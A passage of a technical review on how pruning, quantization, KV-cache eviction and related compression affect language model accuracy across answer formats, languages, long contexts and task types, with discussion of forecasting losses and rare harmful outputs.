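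| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 points, but accuracy on 170 classes shifted relative to that average. The losses were larger than the gains on average, so a small group of classes accounted for most of the drop in accuracy.

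At the 5% level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would look affected by chance alone, so the 58 for 16-bit numbers and the 68 for light pruning are weak evidence of damage. The image counts have no such baseline, but rounding to 16 bits should hardly change a network, and it still produced 2,019 affected images, more than light pruning did. A count of around 2,000 is therefore probably ordinary variation between groups of networks. The 5,136 images at 90% pruning are well above that.

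Hooker and colleagues also showed 1,230 images to 85 volunteers without telling them which ones compression had affected. The volunteers judged that 44% of the affected images required telling apart very similar classes, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, compared with 9% of the others. But they also judged that 59% of the affected images showed several objects that could each have been the answer, compared with 40% of the others, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. So some of the changed answers show a real loss of the ability to distinguish similar classes, while others are different answers for images that have no single right answer.

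Pruning did more harm when the images were distorted. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on ordinary images, by 5 on images with altered brightness, and by 17 on images with impulse noise, in which scattered pixels take extreme values. The relative drop was even larger, at 60%, on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that people selected because networks get them wrong. But the unpruned model scored only 0.89% there, so accuracy fell by about half a point.

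Most experiments on compressed language models compress a copy of a trained model, then give both versions the same questions with the same prompts and settings. A systematic difference between their answers must come from the compression or from the software that runs the compressed version. The comparison is therefore good evidence of what caused a loss in that model, with that method and under those conditions, but poor evidence of how often users would encounter the loss, because researchers pick conditions in which they expect to find one.

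### Answer format

Many language model benchmarks use multiple choice because it is easy to score. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested whether a pruned model that picks the right option can also answer the same question without seeing the options. They used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. Wanda runs the model on sample text, known as calibration text, and scores each weight by its size and the size of the activations it acts on. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights without retraining the model.

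The team took 200 test questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a multilingual collection. Each prompt contained a passage and a question about it. In the open format, the model wrote a short answer by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. In the multiple-choice format, software compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct answer and to three answers from other questions, and picked the most probable answer.

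Pruning lowered accuracy in the open format by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 points in Swahili. (With 200 questions, each is worth half a point, so these two figures probably come from a different set. On the 200 Swahili questions, with shortened passages, the loss was 23.5 points.)

Wen and colleagues then looked only at the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. In Swahili, the pruned model answered 39% of these correctly in multiple choice but incorrectly in the open format. The figure was 35% in Arabic, 34% in Russian, 50% in Bengali and 12% in English. A multiple-choice benchmark would not have detected these losses.

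Testing only questions that the original model got right inflates these percentages somewhat. Even a harmless change makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and this selection excludes the second kind. The English results give a rough idea of the size of this effect, because the pruned model got 12% of the selected open-answer questions wrong although its overall English accuracy hardly changed. The Swahili figure of 39% is more than three times as high, and overall Swahili accuracy also fell sharply, so the selection cannot explain most of that loss.

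The two formats also require different things of the model. Suppose the original gives the first token of the correct answer a probability of 40% and the next most likely token 30%, and pruning swaps the two probabilities. Greedy decoding then starts with the wrong token, and the open answer is wrong. In multiple choice, the correct option will probably still score highest if the three wrong options all start with tokens that have a probability below 1%.

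For questions that the pruned model could still answer only as multiple choice, it gave the first token of the correct answer a median rank of 3.5 among the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median rank was 17. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning usually lowers the rank of an answer instead of erasing it.

They also let each model draw ten random answers per question, using 100 questions in each language:

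| | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer correct | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| Correct answer among ten samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

The pruned model could still produce the correct answer almost as often as before. However, someone would have to recognize it among the ten samples, so a user would not experience 56.3% accuracy. Recovery also varied widely between languages. Where the pruned model's greedy answer was wrong, ten samples included the correct one 59% of the time in Swahili but only 12% of the time in Bengali and Telugu. More of the loss may be permanent in those two languages.

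Multiple-choice accuracy might have held up only because the wrong options were too easy to reject. To check this, the team replaced them with the three other answers whose spelling was closest to the correct one. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.1% with these harder options, and from 90.0% to 86.8% with the standard ones. The share of questions that stayed correct only as multiple choice was 26.5% across all languages, compared with 27.2% with the standard options. An answer with similar spelling can still be implausible. Wrong options from the same passage would be a harder test, since those are the most likely wrong answers in the open format.

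Some of the losses in the open format may be smaller than they look. In the paper's main example, the question is when the Azores were discovered. The original model answers "Around 1427" and the pruned model answers "the 15th century". The scoring software searches the output for the reference answer, so it marks the second reply as wrong, although 1427 is in the 15th century. The pruned model's answer is vaguer, which is a milder loss than a false answer.

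Adding one solved example to the prompt shrank the gap between the two models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili, from 14 to 3.5 in Russian and from 12.5 to 1 in Arabic. The example may have returned the demoted answers to the top rank. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have shown the model how specific an answer should be. Either way, a developer who can add an example to every prompt would avoid much of this loss.

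The model can copy the answer from the passage in the prompt, so a high rank for the correct token does not show that facts from training survived the pruning. Testing whether they did would require questions without a passage.

The same pattern appeared in two other models. After pruning, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 39% of the selected questions correctly only when they were multiple choice, and Phi-3-mini 50%, compared with 28% for Qwen3-8B in the same comparison. The pattern did not appear in the smaller Qwen3 models, which lost at least as much accuracy in multiple choice as in the open format, so an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark would have detected the loss. These results all come from heavy pruning without retraining, and lighter pruning or quantization may have different effects.

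### Length and language

Quantization is useful for long texts because they take up so much memory. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, compared five models with their quantized versions on 9,700 test examples. The models were Llama-3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 in three (7, 32 and 72 billion). All five date from 2024, and newer models or quantization methods may give different results.

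The team tried five quantization methods, two with 8 bits and three with 4. Averaged over all models and tasks, the two 8-bit methods, FP8 and GPTQ-int8, each lost less than one point. One lost 0.2 and the other 0.8, but the paper is inconsistent about which was which, and its tables of regression estimates don't resolve this. Among the 4-bit methods, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and BNB-nf4 6.9. The BNB-nf4 result matters because that method is the 4-bit default in some widely used software.

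The averages combine very different tasks. In RULER, for instance, a model must find the value that belongs to a given key among pairs of keys and values hidden in a long text. At 8,000 tokens, the BNB-nf4 versions did not differ significantly from the originals. At 128,000 tokens, the average loss under 4-bit quantization reached 23 points on the retrieval tasks. By the regression estimates, a typical original scores over 99% on RULER at 8,000 tokens. On a test that easy, a model's retrieval could weaken without any visible change in its score.

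Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the way the models encode position build up over long texts. They didn't test this explanation.

Llama-3.1 70B had the largest loss, with BNB-nf4. Its accuracy on OneRuler, a benchmark of similar retrieval tasks in 26 languages, fell by 59 points (66 in an appendix) on texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Qwen-2.5 72B, which is almost the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same method on the same task. The smaller Llama-3.1 8B lost 31 points with BNB-nf4 on RULER, but on OneRuler it did better with BNB-nf4 than with any of the other four methods. Neither the number of bits nor the size of the model would have been enough to predict these results.

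When one model fails after compression and a similar one is unharmed, the conversion software may also be the cause. Mekala and colleagues found that the standard 8-bit GPTQ recipe damaged Llama-3.1 70B and that a modified recipe restored its accuracy. They ran every version in vLLM, a program in which Kübler and colleagues suspected a bug after their 4-bit Llama-3.3 70B failed. The comparison shows that this particular 4-bit version loses most of its ability to retrieve facts from long texts. Testing whether 4-bit precision itself is the cause would require a second run with different software.

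The 4-bit methods usually did more harm in other languages than in English. On OneRuler's long texts, English accuracy fell by 2.1 to 4.6 points, depending on the method. BNB-nf4 lowered accuracy by 14 points in other languages with large Wikipedias, but by only 8.4 points in Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil, which have smaller ones. With the 8-bit methods, accuracy in all three groups stayed close to the original's, ranging from 1.3 points lower to 1.9 points higher.

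How much a loss in one language matters overall depends on who uses the model. Suppose a service receives 99% of its questions in English and 1% in Swahili, and its model loses as much in each language as the pruned Qwen3-8B did. The average loss is then

0.99 × 1.1 + 0.01 × 21.3 ≈ 1.3 points.

If half of the questions are in Swahili, the average loss is 11.2 points. The loss for Swahili speakers is about 21 points regardless of that share. The experiments provide the losses for this calculation, but only the operator of a service can measure the share of questions in each language.

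Losses were smaller on tasks with long outputs. In CS4, a model writes a story that must satisfy up to 39 constraints, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges how many it meets. More bits did not guarantee a smaller loss on this task. Models compressed with two of the 4-bit methods scored slightly higher than the originals (by 0.3 and 0.8 points), while those compressed with the 8-bit FP8 method scored 1.8 points lower, a significant drop.

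In a test of writing factual biographies, the 8-bit methods stayed within a point of the originals and the 4-bit methods lost 1.3 to 2.1 points. Most of that decline came from replies with no checkable claims. With BNB-nf4, the share of such replies from Llama-3.1 70B rose from 29% to 52%. This change is hard to see from the small drop in the average score.

One of the long-text benchmarks, NoCha, was too hard to be informative. The model judges pairs of claims about a novel, one true and one false, and gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Guessing scores 25% and the original models averaged about 30%, so the small average losses on NoCha are not evidence that quantized models can still reason about books.

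### Task type

Pruning seems to harm some kinds of task much more than others. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) make this a central claim of *UNICOMP*, which compares seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B as the main models. They divided each compressed model's benchmark scores by the original's, then averaged these ratios by type of task. After pruning with Wanda removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, the model kept 83.66% of its performance on knowledge but only 40.15% on reasoning.

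Guessing inflates these ratios on multiple-choice tests, so the last column below gives the share of the original model's lead over random guessing that the pruned model kept.

| Benchmark | Original | Pruned | Score kept | Lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the right ending) | 79.12% | 68.23% | 86% | 80% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 53.50% | 44.97% | 84% | 70% |
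| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 61.38% | 40.59% | 66% | 43% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 33.33% | 23.30% | 70% | none |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.80% | 19.48% | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 30.20% | 7.60% | 25% | 25% |

The first three benchmarks and two others count towards knowledge, and the last three count towards reasoning. Allowing for guessing makes the knowledge results look worse, especially on MMLU. The reasoning average also looks worse, because the pruned model's GPQA-Diamond score, though 70% of the original's, was no better than chance. Pruning still did more damage to reasoning than to knowledge.

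The two groups of benchmarks differ in format as well as in type of task. The knowledge benchmarks are all multiple choice, whereas GSM8K and MATH-500 require the model to write out a solution. Wen and colleagues found that pruning can do more harm in an open format even when the questions are identical, so part of the gap between knowledge and reasoning could come from the format. Asking the knowledge questions without options, and the mathematics questions with them, would help to separate the effect of format from that of task type.

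The gap was also much smaller in the other main model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which kept 90.36% on knowledge and 79.23% on reasoning after the same pruning. Its score on MATH-500 still fell from 75.6% to 42.6%.

Quantization preserved most of the models' performance in these tests. With 4-bit AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.78% of its performance on knowledge and 87.41% on reasoning. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen-2.5-7B kept about 99% on both. After AWQ quantization, both models also matched their originals' scores on an instruction-following benchmark. These benchmarks use short texts, so the results are compatible with the losses Mekala and colleagues found at 128,000 tokens.

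Part of the damage from pruning depends on the calibration text. Wanda and a similar method, SparseGPT, normally use ordinary web pages to decide which weights to keep. When von Rad and colleagues gave SparseGPT mathematics and science questions instead, the pruned Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55% with the same amount of pruning, and the model kept its performance on knowledge. However, some of the calibration questions came from GSM8K, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of mathematics. The same change made no significant difference to quantized models.

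Wen and colleagues found that calibrating on several languages instead of only English raised the pruned Qwen3-8B's accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions. The gap between the two scores stayed at about 44 points, so multiple choice did not become a better guide to open answers.

Von Rad and colleagues also measured safety, fairness and privacy in 17 combinations of model and compression method. The share of general performance a model kept had almost no correlation with the share of its safety score it kept (−0.04). For Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GPTQ preserved nearly all of the knowledge score but only 84% of the safety score, while Wanda preserved all of the safety score but much less of the knowledge score. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not statistically significant either. However, with only 17 combinations, a correlation has to be close to 0.5 to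 reach significance, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Truthfulness, ethics and robustness to altered inputs correlated strongly with general performance (0.73 to 0.90).

### Several instructions in one prompt

Compression can also have uneven effects within a single prompt. Some methods, called eviction methods, save memory by deleting the keys and values of selected tokens from the KV cache, so the model can no longer look up those tokens directly. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They used 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a particular language.

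As the methods deleted more of the cache, the models stopped following some kinds of instruction much earlier than others. The decline tended to begin sooner when a prompt contained several instructions. A model might therefore carry out most of a prompt correctly but ignore one part of it, without any sign to the user. An average over all instructions would show only a modest loss.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for this. Some instructions are fragile even when they stand alone, because their meaning depends on a few tokens. The eviction methods also delete a larger share of some instructions than of others. To test the effect of this imbalance, the team changed each method to keep the same fraction of tokens from every instruction, without changing the total number kept.

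This raised the average combined score for following two instructions in the same prompt for all ten pairings of method and model. In four pairings, the gain was smaller than the team's reported uncertainty. The largest gains were for StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and deletes everything in between. Uneven deletion therefore contributes to the losses for some methods, but its effect is minor or uncertain for others.

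The order of the instructions also mattered, and its effect differed between methods and models. A test suite that always uses the same order can therefore miss a loss that appears when a user arranges the instructions differently. Running each prompt in several orders would catch more of these cases without new test items.

The experiments covered only eviction from a prompt that the system already has in full. Systems can also evict parts of the cache while the model is writing, when nobody yet knows which earlier tokens it will need. Chen and colleagues expect similar problems in that case but did not test for them. Their remedy would also be harder to apply then, because it requires identifying where each instruction begins and ends.

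## Predicting losses that were not tested

The compressed models in these experiments lost different abilities depending on the model, the method and the conditions. There is still good reason to expect a pattern in the losses, and without one developers would have to test every new simplified model from scratch. Ordinary pruning or rounding disturbs most of the network's calculations a little, so it is unlikely to produce a model that goes wrong on a single input, like the one used to prove that a finite suite can miss a failure. A compressed model should therefore lose the answers it only just gets right sooner than the ones it gets right by a wide margin, whatever the exact disturbance.

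Semantic dementia gradually destroys knowledge of words and things. Patients tend to lose unfamiliar knowledge before familiar knowledge, and the ability to name an object before the ability to recognize it. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) tested whether damaged language models also lose their abilities in a regular order.

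### One order under different kinds of damage

They damaged eight open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons in the feed-forward networks, and removing whole layers. The other three were the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT and the quantization method GPTQ. They applied each method at several strengths and tested more than 1,100 conditions in total.

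Wang and Bagci used 16 tasks with 300 questions each. Six were simple exercises: adding two, three or four two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, looking up a code in a list, and copying a nonsense word. The other ten came from benchmarks of science, general knowledge and common sense. The model had to answer each question in four formats: choosing among given answers, writing the bare answer, putting it in a JSON template (a standard format for structured data), and writing it twice. Wang and Bagci preregistered their main tests, writing down their predictions and the thresholds for success in advance. For some of the later tests, they used existing model outputs but fixed the analysis before running it.

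Their model starts from the share c of its lead over guessing that a damaged model keeps on a task:

c = (accuracy after damage − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

c ≈ exp(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks, and n is the fragility of a task in a given format. The values of n were fitted separately for each model and kind of damage, so the formula doesn't force the tasks to fail in the same order every time.

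To illustrate the formula with invented values, suppose a calibration task with a fragility of 1 keeps 74% of its lead after compression. Since exp(−0.3) is about 0.74, h is 0.3. A second task has a fragility of 0.5, an original accuracy of 80% and no chance of a lucky guess. It should keep exp(−0.15), or 86%, of its lead, which leaves an accuracy of 69%. A third task has a fragility of 2, four answer options and an original accuracy of 85%. It should keep exp(−0.6), or 55%, of its 60-point lead over guessing, which leaves an accuracy of 58%. If every task instead kept 74% of its lead, the predictions would be 59% for the second task and 69% for the third, which would wrongly rank the third above the second.

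The tasks failed in much the same order under compression as under random damage. Within a model, the median correlation between task fragilities under the two was 0.875, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The order was also similar across models, with median correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 under each kind of random damage and about 0.92 under both pruning methods. A few very easy or very hard tasks could produce such figures alone, so Wang and Bagci removed the three least fragile tasks and the most fragile one. The correlation between compression and random damage fell to 0.73, still far above the 0.18 that correlations with shuffled task labels rarely exceeded.

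### What makes an ability fragile

The best explanation found for the order in which tasks failed is the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one in the original model. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model. The original model's accuracy predicted the order less well in most models, so the pattern is more than a tendency for hard tasks to fail first.

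A short derivation connects margins to the formula. Suppose damage adds a random disturbance of typical size s to an answer's margin m. Whether the answer survives then depends only on the ratio m/s. The formula multiplies a task's fragility by the damage's strength, and the only function of m/s that separates into a factor for m and a factor for s is a power. Fragility must therefore be proportional to 1/m^β for some number β. In the eight models the median estimate of β was 1.95, with individual estimates from 0.74 to 3.07. If β is 2, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile, so damage that leaves the more secure task with 90% of its lead leaves the other with 0.9^4, or 66%, of its lead. The relation needs confirmation because the estimates vary widely and Wang and Bagci tested it on data they had already seen.

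Within a task, rare answers tended to fail first. The analysis covered only capitals the original model knew, and counted how often each appears with its country in Dolma, an open collection of training text. Common pairs survived more damage in all eight models, with a median correlation of 0.42 between frequency and survival. The correlation was 0.08 for codes that the model only had to copy from the prompt, as one would expect if the effect comes from remembered facts.

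Fragility under compression also depended on the answer format. Compared with choosing an answer, it was 1.4 times as high for writing the bare answer, 2.1 times as high for JSON and 6.5 times as high for writing the answer twice. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that pruned models can pick answers they no longer write. But much of the extra fragility came from failing to follow the templates. At intermediate damage, when models failed to write an answer twice, 83% of the incorrect outputs broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer.

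### From an order to an accuracy

To predict how much accuracy a compressed model keeps, Wang and Bagci estimated h from four calibration tasks and used it to predict scores on the other twelve. They compared several sources for the fragilities:

| Basis for the prediction | Median error, Wanda | SparseGPT | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task loses the same share | 20.0 points | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| Original accuracy | 18.5 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
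| Answer format alone | 17.3 | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| Original answer margins, plus format | 13.3 | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| Fragilities from other model families | 11.7 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| The model's own fragilities | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Predicting losses from the model's own fragilities cut the error almost in half. In all 23 combinations of model and compression method, it was more accurate than assuming a uniform decline. Fragilities taken from other model families worked nearly as well, so a developer might not need to damage the original model.

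The twelve tasks were held out only from the estimate of h. Wang and Bagci had already measured how fragile each one was under random damage, in the same model or in others. The results therefore show that measurements on known tasks can help predict the effects of a new kind of damage. Predicting a loss in an ability that nobody has measured is harder. Predictions from answer margins come closest to doing this, but they still require questions that test the ability in the original model.

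### Where the predictions failed

The preregistered target was a median error of at most 10 percentage points, and the predictions missed it for all three compression methods. Wang and Bagci note that two runs of the same random damage at the same strength differ by 11.7 points, which they treat as roughly the limit of how accurate predictions can be. That limit seems too lenient. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, a perfect prediction of the average would miss a single run by only 11.7/√2, or about 8.3 points, because the difference between two runs includes the chance variation of both.

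An error of 11 points is also large for the cases developers care about most, where a lightly compressed model may have lost only one or two points somewhere. The accuracy predictions instead covered models that had typically lost between 10% and 90% of their lead over guessing. With mild compression, the fragilities still put the losses in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. This ranking can help a tester decide where to look, but it can't show that a loss is below one point.

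The order of losses did not transfer between models under GPTQ. The median correlation was 0.095, below the preregistered threshold of 0.6. Within each model, the order under GPTQ still resembled the order under random damage, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.90. The evidence for the failure is fairly thin, since it comes from only six pairs of models, and fragilities from other families predicted accuracy after GPTQ about as well as after pruning. Still, this study does not support using the order of losses in one quantized model to predict the order in another.

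Tasks with long answers did not reliably keep their fragility rankings either. Wang and Bagci tested four models on mathematics with written-out working, programming, instruction following and function calling (producing commands for other software). When the damage changed from noise to Wanda, only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model stayed within 25 percentile points of their previous rank, short of the threshold of 12. Mathematics became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. This seriously limits the prediction of untested losses, since people often use language models for long answers.

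Wang and Bagci also tested localized damage by removing a block of consecutive layers near the end of the network, but only three models had enough measurable tasks, and the test required five. The resulting order of tasks had a correlation of −0.04 with the order under noise in Qwen2.5-7B, and just over 0.5 in the other two models. This matters for architectural changes such as an attention window, which often affect only one function.

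They also looked for a measure that could predict lost accuracy without an answer key. The best one was the rate at which models broke the answer-twice template, but it explained at most 38% of the variation, short of the preregistered threshold of 50%. The rise in loss on a sample text predicted lost accuracy less well than guessing the average. A developer who wants to check for lost knowledge therefore still needs questions with known answers.

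### Laws for mathematics, code and question answering

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, tried to predict losses from the amount of compression and the properties of the original model. They measured cross-entropy, in nats, on reference answers to 64 problems each in mathematics, programming and multi-hop question answering, which requires the model to combine several facts. A rise of 1 nat means that the probability the model gives to each correct token falls, on average, to about 37% of its previous value.

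For pruning, they fitted the formula

rise in loss = A × (r/0.3)^γ,

where r is the share of weights removed and A is the rise at 30%. They estimate A from the model's size, its amount of training and its original loss. In Pythia, a family of open research models, γ was 3.75 for mathematics. Removing 30% of the weights therefore does 3^3.75, or about 62, times as much damage as removing 10%. If the rise at 30% is 0.62 nats, the rise at 10% is only 0.01, which is about the size of the noise in their measurements. A clean result after light pruning says very little about heavier pruning, and Cheng and colleagues indeed found that calibrating the formula on the lightest pruning only amplified the noise.

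Quantization had more of a threshold effect. In 14 models, 8-bit and 6-bit weights left the loss within 0.01 nats of the original. With 3-bit weights, the loss rose by 6 to 28 nats on all three capabilities in 12 of the 14 models. Extrapolating from the 8-bit and 6-bit results could not have predicted this increase. The rounding method was simple, and methods such as GPTQ are designed to do less damage.

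The pruning formula reduced the amount of testing needed. Fitted to half as many pruned versions, it predicted mathematics and code losses in new models with an error within 0.02 nats of that of a regression fitted to all of them. But the fitted values did not transfer to other settings. Predictions based on values from Pythia were off by 0.4 to 1.9 nats on OLMo-2, another open model family, and predictions that used the original model's properties were off by 0.6 to 4.5 nats outside the tested range of pruning. For a Pythia model larger than any in the fit, the median loss of the smaller models was a more accurate prediction than a regression on the model's properties. The 80% prediction intervals contained only 67% to 78% of the results, so they were too narrow even on average.

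Cheng and colleagues also report that compression harmed the three capabilities "in no fixed order". Under light pruning, question answering suffered least in the Qwen3 models and most in the Gemma 3 models. This appears to contradict Wang and Bagci, who found an order that most models shared. The difference is probably due partly to what the studies measured, since reference solutions in mathematics and code are long texts, and Wang and Bagci's order did not hold for long answers either.

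The pruning method may also affect whether models lose capabilities in the same order. The main comparison used global magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights anywhere in the model, regardless of what they do. Cheng and colleagues also tried Wanda, which takes some account of what weights do, on one Qwen3 and one Gemma 3 model, each with 4 billion parameters. When Wanda removed 50%, 60% or 70% of the weights, both models lost most on code, less on mathematics and nothing on question answering. With magnitude pruning, the order differed between the two models at each of these levels. Two models are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that a shared order is more likely when the pruning method considers what the weights do.

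### Model size

Developers often try a compression method on a small model first because it costs less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason the result may not hold for a larger model. The paper studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Each attention step in a transformer consists of several parallel calculations called heads. Some heads find the right name and raise its logit, while others, called copy-suppression heads, lower it.

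When the team damaged the heads that find the name, the rest of the network compensated to varying degrees. The suppressing heads had less to suppress, so they subtracted less, and other heads also changed their contributions. When the damage removed 0.5 logits of support for the right name in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, these changes restored about 0.55 logits, so the output was slightly better than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

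Rounding the same heads to 4 bits had a similar effect. The share of damage that reached the output rose unevenly from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% to 98%. But when the team removed half of all heads at random, repair showed no steady trend with model size. The clearest results come from damage aimed at the heads that do the task, and they cover only this one kind of sentence.

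In Cheng and colleagues' results, removing weights did not consistently do more damage to larger models. With half of the weights removed, mathematics loss rose by 4.72 nats in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.67 in the 14-billion-parameter one. But with 30% removed, it rose by 4.04 nats in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and by only 0.68 in the 12-billion-parameter version. In OLMo-3, which has 32 billion parameters, it rose by just 0.01.

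These findings are compatible, because Gupta and colleagues held the damage to the relevant heads roughly constant, while Cheng and colleagues held the share of removed weights constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pruning removes 2 logits of support for the right answer from a small model and the network repairs 80% of that loss, so the output loses 0.4 logits. If the same pruning removes only 0.4 logits from a large model and the network repairs 30%, the output loses 0.28. The larger model repairs a smaller share of the damage but still loses less. A developer can't tell from a test on a small model which effect will dominate in a large one.

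### Whether knowledge or reasoning fails first

Von Rad and colleagues found that pruned models kept more of their knowledge than of their reasoning. Wang and Bagci argue that "knowledge" is too broad a category for such a ranking. Naming capitals was among the least fragile tasks in every model, but questions on history, nutrition, geography and psychology were more fragile than the average task. The fragility of reasoning also varied with difficulty. Arithmetic became more fragile with each extra number to add in all 20 cases they examined.

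They also rechecked 13 published rankings of tasks by fragility. After they allowed for guessing or compared tasks in the same format, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed in nine of the rankings. Some of the figures are approximate because they were read off charts, but the result supports the suspicion that answer format explains some of the gap between knowledge and reasoning.

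The other two studies can't settle the question. The multi-hop questions in Cheng and colleagues require both facts and reasoning. A lower loss on them also did not always mean better answers, since in four pruned versions of OLMo-3 32B the loss fell but the share of exactly correct answers did not rise. The task in Gupta and colleagues requires finding a name in the prompt, which tests neither recall of trained facts nor multi-step reasoning. The evidence better supports the prediction that a model will first lose rare facts and answers it prefers only by a small margin. Long chains of reasoning may often be among the early losses, but their place in the order has to be measured for each method.

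### Forecasting rare failures

The predictions so far concern average performance on a task, but some failures are so rare that no test has produced them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies behaviours such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A single reply either contains the instructions or doesn't, but each query has some probability of producing them each time someone sends it. Measuring these probabilities gives testers information even when every reply they have seen was harmless.

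Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

with C and k constant. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three standard patterns under fairly general conditions. They estimate C and k from the ten highest scores in a test and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries.

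Suppose, using invented values, that one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If Q is the probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, −ln Q is 6.9 for the first group and 4.6 for the second, so a tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by two thirds. If this pattern continues, −ln Q is 3.1 for one query in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%. We would then predict from a test of 1,000 queries that the worst of 100,000 queries produces the behaviour about one time in eight.

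Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of one specific harmful reply among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

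The method assumes that the queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough to show the shape of the tail. With only ten scores, the result is sensitive to which queries are in the sample. The team did not check forecasts more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and their main experiments did not include compressed models.

A developer could adapt this method by treating a wrong answer as the behaviour and estimating how often the simplified model gives a wrong answer to each request. This might work for quantization, where answers can become less certain before they become wrong. It would not work for an attention window if every sampled text fits inside the window.

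### Using a forecast without relying on it

Prediction is most useful when the new condition lies between conditions already measured, the change disturbs the network broadly, and someone has checked the method on similar cases. It can then give a rough estimate of an untested ability. To certify that ability, a developer would also need a guarantee that the pattern behind the estimate holds for this particular change, and the pattern itself has been tested in only a finite number of cases. The order that Wang and Bagci found held across models under four kinds of random damage and two pruning methods. It failed under GPTQ, even though those six results gave good reason to expect it to hold again.

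With a typical error of 11 points, a forecast also can't replace a paired test with a margin of one or two points, but it can help a developer choose which slices to include in that test. If there are 500 possible slices and enough questions for 50, most of those 50 could cover rare facts, narrow answer margins and strict output formats. It would be sensible to include a few slices that the forecast rates as safe, because a large loss there would show that the forecast doesn't fit this model.

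## Disabling components and proving equivalence

Benchmark scores, and forecasts based on them, show how well a simplified model answers questions but not how it arrives at the answers. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine its internals. In component ablation, they switch off part of the network and see which results change. In formal equivalence checking, they use the weights of the original and simplified models to prove a limit on how far the outputs can differ over a whole region of inputs.

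### Converting a transformer to hybrid attention

Full attention weights each value v by the exponential of q · k, where q is the query and k the key. Linear attention replaces the exponential with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a function that turns one vector into another. The output becomes

φ(q) · Σφ(kᵢ)vᵢ / φ(q) · Σφ(kᵢ).

Neither sum depends on q, so the software can update both with each new token and then discard that token's key and value. The two sums form the fixed-size running summary.

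Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often convert an existing transformer, which takes at most about 0.02% of the original training data. Linear attention alone tends to lose a lot of accuracy, so a method called LoLCATs combines it with sliding-window attention. LoLCATs first trains φ so that the combined output of the two matches the output of full attention, then trains small additions to the attention weights to recover accuracy.

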